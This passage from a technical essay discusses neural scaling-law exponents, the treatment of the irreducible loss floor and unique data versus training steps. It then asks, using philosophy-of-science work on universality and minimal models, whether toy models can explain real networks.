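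Nobody appears to have published a direct reply by early December 2026. In the closest work, *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) studied model width instead of training time. They solved a toy model that predicts each token from the one before it, with fixed random embeddings of limited width. Its scaling depends on how unevenly words are distributed, and its predicted curves closely match experiments on WikiText-2 and OpenWebText. They suggest that the uneven statistics of language may explain scaling with both width and training time. That conflicts with Liu and Gore's view that data mostly affect the constants, but a model with fixed embeddings can't be used to test what happens when attention learns to focus.

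### The floor under the loss

Much of the disagreement over exponents depends on how researchers treat the irreducible loss. If the loss is $L = L_0 + c\,x^{-\alpha}$, where $x$ is the amount of data or training, the slope of the curve on logarithmic axes is not $\alpha$. It is

$$\text{apparent exponent} = \alpha\,\frac{L - L_0}{L}$$

When half of the loss lies above the floor, a researcher who ignores the floor gets half the true exponent. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that ignoring it can easily cause an error of more than a factor of two. When they fitted the loss of six Pythia models against model size, leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the squared error almost ten times as large. The February paper makes the same criticism of Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 data exponent of 0.095, which is far below the Chinchilla values.

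The September paper raises this objection against Cagnetta and colleagues, whose fits leave out the floor even though their theory includes one. The objection is correct, but it weakens the theory less than it seems to, because Cagnetta and colleagues also left the floor out when they measured $g$. If usable context sets the loss, a model's loss equals the uncertainty that remains at the longest context it can use, so ignoring the floor shrinks both slopes by the same factor. The predicted and fitted exponents should still agree, provided the two fits cover matching ranges.

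However, 0.185 would no longer be the exponent for the loss above the floor, so we couldn't compare it directly with 1/3. A true exponent of 1/3 would look like 0.18 on TinyStories if 55% of the loss were above the floor, and like 0.14 on WikiText if 42% were. An ignored floor should also flatten the curve as data increase, because it becomes a larger share of the loss. The fitted exponent for TinyStories did fall, from 0.177–0.195 with the five smallest amounts of data to 0.149–0.175 with twelve amounts. Cagnetta and colleagues expect some flattening for another reason, since the usable context eventually approaches the longest context the model accepts. Estimating the floor and repeating both fits would help separate these explanations.

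Fitting a floor creates the opposite problem, because a change in the floor can make up for a change in the exponent. For example, the curves

$$2 + x^{-1/3} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1.92 + 1.08\,x^{-0.28}$$

differ by less than 1% everywhere between $x = 1$ and $x = 100$. The Pythia fits use three adjustable numbers for each model and at most 13 measurements, so small errors in the loss could move the exponent noticeably.

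Other fits that include a floor give a wider range of exponents. Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla results separately for each model size and got data exponents mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.41 after dropping two outliers. In one set of experiments on real text, their own two-layer transformers had a mean data exponent of 0.51. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cautions that scaling exponents may not be universal and that even the power-law form may be an artefact of fits that are not flexible enough.

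Supporters of the softmax explanation can reply that their exponent applies to the sum of the learning rates, which isn't proportional to the amount of data when learning rates and batch sizes change between runs. This reply is fair, but it weakens their support from Chinchilla, because Chinchilla's exponents are also for data.

### Unique data or training steps

The two groups also ran different experiments. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) gives the relation between the quantities involved:

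$$\text{unique examples} \times \text{passes} = \text{batch size} \times \text{steps}$$

Language models have usually trained on their data only once, so with a fixed batch size, a power law in data is also a power law in steps. Cagnetta and colleagues trained for many passes, trying 8 to 20 for their GPT-2-style models and up to 64 for their Llama-style models, and kept the settings that gave the lowest loss on text outside the training set. Their curves therefore show the effect of more unique data when a model has plenty of steps to learn from it. Since the Pythia curves show the effect of more training when most of the data are fresh, both exponents could be right for their own experiments.

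Liu and Gore suggest that the two theories describe different periods of training. Early on, a model's output probabilities are fairly flat, and the exponent depends on the data. Later the probabilities become peaked, and the exponent depends on the softmax instead. This doesn't fit Cagnetta and colleagues' experiments very well, because each point on their curves is a finished model, not an early moment in a longer run.

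There is also a reason to expect the reverse order. Suppose that limited context and slow softmax training each add a term to the loss, with exponents of 0.185 and 1/3 respectively. If the two terms start out equal, a thousandfold increase in both data and training reduces the softmax term to 10% of its earlier size but the context term only to 28%, so the context term eventually dominates. The late Pythia curves nevertheless have exponents near 1/3. The context term may be small at that scale, its exponent may be larger once the floor is subtracted, or the fitted floor may have absorbed part of it.

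Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by varying the amount of unique data and the number of steps independently. The figures below are for the loss above the floor, assuming an exponent of 0.185 for usable context and the same learning rate throughout.

| Comparison | If usable context sets the loss | If softmax training sets the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of steps, but one pass over 10 billion tokens instead of ten passes over 1 billion | 35% lower | Little change, if 1 billion tokens are varied enough |
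| Same 10 billion tokens, but four passes instead of one | Little change, once the model has learned what the text offers | 37% lower |

The comparison needs care because too many passes lead to memorization, which neither formula includes. It would also need models of a reasonable size. *High-Dimensional Statistics* notes that scaling experiments are too expensive for most researchers to run systematically, but the 160-million-parameter run from September suggests that a small version is feasible.

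Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes over the data are nearly as good as fresh data, which favours the softmax explanation for ordinary training. Extra copies of a text don't make a weak connection between distant tokens any easier to tell from chance, so they shouldn't lengthen the usable context. If they help almost as much as new text, a model must learn far less from one pass than the data allows. But repetition becomes less useful with more passes, so the supply of unique text must matter eventually.

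Developers would act differently depending on which limit they face. Liu and Gore argue that the number of steps limits current training more than the supply of unique text does. If so, a developer who runs short of new text could keep lowering the loss by training longer on existing text, as long as it is good and varied enough. Better optimizers would also help. If usable context is the limit, longer training soon stops lowering the loss, and the developer needs more text or a network that learns more from the same text. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that such networks may exist, because convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition, learn some simple artificial languages from less data than transformers do.

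## Can a model explain without sharing the mechanism?

Some philosophers of physics think the demand for a shared mechanism is too strict. Physicists use models to explain how water flows even though the models are wrong about nearly all of water's microscopic details. The models work because most of those details make no difference to the flow. If most details of a neural network made no difference to its learning curve, a linear regression could explain a ResNet's curve without resembling the ResNet internally.

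### A crude model of water

*Minimal Model Explanations* (Batterman and Rice, 2014) defends this view with the example of the lattice gas automaton. In this model of a fluid, particles move on a hexagonal grid, each taking one step per tick in one of six directions. When particles collide with momenta that add up to zero, as when two meet head-on, their directions turn by 60 degrees. Real water molecules move in any direction at a wide range of speeds, and they attract one another. Yet when physicists average the model over thousands of particles and steps, it flows through a pipe as water does, fastest in the middle and slowing towards the walls along a parabola.

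Batterman and Rice argue that this flow is explained by showing that the differences between the lattice gas and water don't matter, not by pointing to features the two have in common.

Physicists can give such a demonstration with renormalization, a procedure that discards fine detail step by step. In a large grid of arrows that point up or down, each round replaces every block of four arrows with one that points the way most of them did, then shrinks the grid to its old spacing. After ten rounds, about one arrow remains for every million in the original grid. Some systems that start out very different reach the same state, where further rounds change nothing. These systems form a universality class.

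Statistics has a simpler example. Take a random quantity with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and replace it with the rescaled sum of two independent copies:

$$X \;\to\; \frac{X_1 + X_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Each round leaves the variance at 1 but shrinks the skewness, which measures how lopsided the distribution is, by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. Waiting times for random events have a skewness of 2, and ten rounds reduce it to 0.06. The other peculiarities fade too, until only the bell curve remains. The same happens to any quantity with a finite variance. This explains why totals of coin tosses have the same shape as totals of dice rolls, without any account of how coins or dice work.

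For fluids, the features that matter are locality, conservation and symmetry. Particles affect only their neighbours, collisions preserve the number of particles and their total momentum, and no direction is special. An earlier lattice gas used a square grid, which doesn't have enough symmetry, so its flow depended on the grid's orientation.

Applied to a neural network, the argument goes as follows:

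1. All systems in a universality class have the same large-scale behaviour, whatever their other details.
2. The toy model and the target model belong to the same class.
3. Therefore, the toy model explains the target model's behaviour.

The two premises guarantee that the target behaves like the toy, which a matching curve can't do, but they don't require the two to work in similar ways. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns*, a later defence of this approach, allows a class to include systems with very different causes and mechanisms. The doubts are about whether the toy *explains* the target and how anyone knows that the second premise is true.

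### Lange's objections

Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, objected that Batterman and Rice's account makes explanation run in both directions. If the lattice gas explains water because both belong to the same class, then water should also explain the lattice gas, but no physicist uses a real fluid to explain a simple model. Lange added that membership in a class is itself a common feature, so Batterman and Rice seem to have returned to the kind of account they reject. Lange also rejected their requirement to explain why such different systems share the important features, because a symmetry can explain how a fluid behaves even if nobody knows why the fluid has that symmetry.

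In *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, McKenna replies that Batterman and Rice wanted to explain why so many different systems flow alike, and never meant the model to explain one particular fluid. The proof that the details are irrelevant explains this pattern. The lattice gas and water are both instances of the pattern, so neither has to explain the other.

The reply answers the point about direction, but it doesn't much help a researcher who has only a toy model and a matching curve. McKenna accepts that the lattice gas wouldn't explain the behaviour of any real fluid without the renormalization argument, because the resemblance might then be only a "helpful coincidence of mathematical detail". Nobody has a comparable argument connecting a linear regression to a ResNet.

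In *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, Povich (2016) doubts that even renormalization is enough, because it shows that details are irrelevant without showing why. Similarly, knowing that the cerebellum appears to be irrelevant to consciousness, even though it has more neurons than the cerebral cortex, doesn't explain why. Renormalization also can't explain why water belongs to the class and liquid crystals don't. To explain that, physicists had to study liquid crystals, whose rod-shaped particles tend to line up and give the fluid a preferred direction.

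Povich concludes that the lattice gas explains the flow because it correctly represents the features on which the flow depends, so people can use it to work out what would happen if those features were different. This seems a better account of the example, because removing the symmetry makes the flow depend on direction in both the lattice gas and real fluids. Matching changes have matching effects, so the two share a mechanism at a coarse level of detail, as the spring and the circuit do. On this account, researchers still have to find a shared mechanism, but they can use universality to determine how much detail to leave out when they look for it.

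### How to tell whether a network belongs

In deep learning, the argument usually fails at the second premise, because researchers infer that the target belongs to the class from the curve they want to explain. If a model's loss falls with an exponent of 1/3, they assign the model to the class with that exponent, then cite the class to explain the exponent. But at least six mechanisms can give an exponent of 1/3. Grokking has the same problem, because Levi and colleagues' linear regression and Nanda and colleagues' transformer show the same delayed rise in accuracy for different reasons.

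Batterman and Rice's other example shows what better evidence looks like. Ronald Fisher explained why so many species have about as many males as females. When males are scarce, a newborn male has better mating prospects, so parents who tend to have sons end up with more grandchildren. Males then become more common until the advantage disappears. The argument applies to both sheep and mule deer, as long as raising a son takes the same resources, on average, as raising a daughter. A biologist can measure those resources without counting males and females. Bees don't meet the condition, so the biologist would know in advance not to expect equal numbers.

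Researchers could do something similar with a neural network by varying details that are irrelevant under the theory and checking that the exponent stays the same. They should also vary something that is relevant under the theory and check that the exponent changes. Otherwise, the exponent may seem constant only because their measurements are too imprecise to detect a change.

In June 2026, Liu and Gore proposed that the exponents are universal, meaning that the details of data and architecture don't affect them, and they give some of this evidence. The loss curves of three model families, Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer, are compatible with the proposal. Liu and Gore also cite a finding that Muon, a newer optimizer, speeds up training by a constant factor and leaves the exponent similar. This finding is the right kind of evidence because it comes from changing one detail and measuring the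 exponent again.

The comparison between families is weaker. The families differ in many ways at once, but they all use softmax, so the comparison doesn't vary the feature that should matter most. Liu and Gore also fixed the exponents in advance in their main fits.

Liu and Gore also chose which models to include partly by looking at the loss. They expect their laws to hold only for large, well-trained models, so they left the two smallest Pythia models out of the fits for width and depth, because the loss that remained after training wasn't yet dominated by the models' size. They also left out the Chinchilla runs with the least data, which they said clearly don't follow the predicted scaling. Excluding small models is reasonable, since such laws are only approximate for them. But unless researchers decide beforehand how large is large enough, they can dismiss any model that doesn't fit as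 too small.

Barkeshli and colleagues' results on ordinary text could raise this issue, because the size exponent changed with the training setup. Liu and Gore could reply that two-layer networks are too small to count. That may be true, but the reply would be more convincing if they had stated a minimum size beforehand.

Liu and Gore acknowledge that their hypothesis needs more verification and leave controlled changes in data and architecture to future work. They predict that the exponents will stay the same in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, and in looped transformers, which reuse the same layers. Researchers should also test a model in which no softmax has to become sharply peaked, since its loss should deviate from the one-third law.

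Cagnetta and colleagues in effect propose a different class, consisting of networks that quickly learn to use the context within their reach. Their formula should hold for any such network, with an exponent that depends on the text.

| | Liu and Gore | Cagnetta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of changing the text | Exponent stays the same | Exponent changes |
| Effect of changing the architecture | None, if a softmax still has to become sharply peaked | None, if the network still learns quickly within the usable context |
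| Outside the class | Models whose probabilities stay fairly flat | Shallow networks, models with fixed features, and models that count word sequences |

The proposals differ on which details are irrelevant, and appealing to "universality" isn't enough by itself to settle the question. Researchers could train one architecture on several texts with very different statistics, fit the exponents freely, and see whether they change. TinyStories and WikiText are a poor pair for this test because their predicted exponents are so close.

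### Useful without an agreed mechanism

A more practical defence of toy models is that an explanation should be useful, whether or not it identifies the target's mechanism. Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that the complete record of a network's arithmetic is already a perfect explanation of everything the network does. Given the parameters, data and training rule, a computer can calculate every step of training and therefore every bump in the loss curve. This record contains the whole mechanism in the finest detail, but researchers learn almost nothing from it, so sharing a mechanism is not enough to make an explanation good.

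They prefer explanations that help with problems beyond the original phenomenon. One of their examples is the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2019. It holds that a large untrained network contains a much smaller one that could match its accuracy if trained alone. Nobody has found a practical way to identify the smaller network before training, and Frankle no longer recommends lottery tickets as a research area. But the idea that a small share of the weights matters most has influenced methods for compressing and fine-tuning networks.

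Jeffares and van der Schaar concede that usefulness is hard to predict, though they think researchers can do better than chance. Usefulness also depends partly on mechanism. Their deliberately absurd theory about prime-numbered parameters is useless elsewhere because prime numbers cause neither double descent nor grokking. An explanation that identifies real causes is more likely to work in a new setting.

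Fitted scaling laws are the best evidence for the pragmatic view. Developers have used them for years to plan large training runs without agreeing on what determines the exponents. For example, if the exponents for data and model size are both 1/3, the two should grow in proportion, so a developer with 100 times the compute should use ten times the parameters and ten times the data, regardless of why the exponents are 1/3.

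Liu and Gore make a similar calculation for a model's shape. A transformer with width $m$ and $\ell$ layers has about $12m^2\ell$ parameters, so making it 1% wider without adding parameters means making it about 2% shallower. If the loss includes the terms $c_m/m$ and $c_\ell/\ell$, the best shape is the one at which such a trade gains nothing:

$$\frac{c_m}{m} = \frac{2c_\ell}{\ell} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{m}{\ell} = \frac{c_m}{2c_\ell}$$

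For the Chinchilla models, the fitted ratio is about 64, so a model with a width of 4,096 should have 64 layers. But ratios from about 20 to 180 raise the loss above the floor by less than 5%, so developers can come close to the best shape by trial and error. The popularity of ratios near 64 is therefore weak evidence for the theory.

Developers also use small models to choose settings for large ones. In a standard setup, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so a value that works for a small network may fail for a large one. Greg Yang and colleagues found how to adjust starting weights and learning rates with width so that the best base learning rate hardly changes. According to Simon and colleagues, the theory behind this method describes infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully account for its success at practical widths. Developers can still rely on the method because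 they can test it at several widths before a large run.

In their case for a scientific theory of deep learning, Simon and colleagues call for a "learning mechanics" that starts from a basic description of training and makes numerical predictions that experiments can check. It should also be useful in practice and explicit about where it stops working. They value solvable models because these "reveal phenomena and mechanisms to look for" in realistic networks. On this view, a toy model suggests a candidate mechanism, which researchers still have to test in those networks. Fitted laws are also a starting point. Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Boyle's law of gases began as patterns in measurements, and physicists explained them later.

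Simon and colleagues also cite universality as a reason to expect a simple theory. For example, image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. But they note that whether networks' internal representations seem to converge depends heavily on how researchers compare them. They expect a theory of realistic networks to fail in many small, handcrafted cases. If they are right, a toy model could fall outside a class that includes every large network.

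### When the mechanism matters

A fitted law is enough for a developer who stays within the range of the fit and changes nothing else. Beyond that range, curves that looked the same can separate. For example, $2 + x^{-1/3}$ and $1.92 + 1.08\,x^{-0.28}$ nearly coincide up to $x = 100$, but reach 2.01 and 1.94 at $x = 1{,}000{,}000$. Between those two points, the curve with the smaller exponent predicts about a third more improvement. A developer who knew the mechanism might know which exponent to use and where the law should stop holding. If usable context determines the law, for instance, it should fail near the model's context limit.

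How well researchers can forecast a new ability also depends on the mechanism. If a model's score jumps because the scoring is all-or-nothing, they can predict the jump from the loss per token in smaller models. If the jump depends on chance differences between training runs, they can estimate what share of runs will succeed but can't be sure about the next one, however well their curve fits past models.

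Developers who want to change a network have to know which part to change. A developer who redesigned the output layer because of the first softmax explanation for the exponent of 1/3 would probably have been disappointed, because later evidence pointed to attention.

Knowing the mechanism also helps predict the side effects of a remedy. In the regression model of double descent, discarding the directions in which the data barely vary removes the peak, and this does little harm if those directions contain mostly noise. In Stephenson and Lee's experiment with photographs, similar treatment also raised test error, probably because the discarded components contained useful information. Correcting the wrong labels would have kept that information, but it would have removed the peak only if the wrong labels were causing it.
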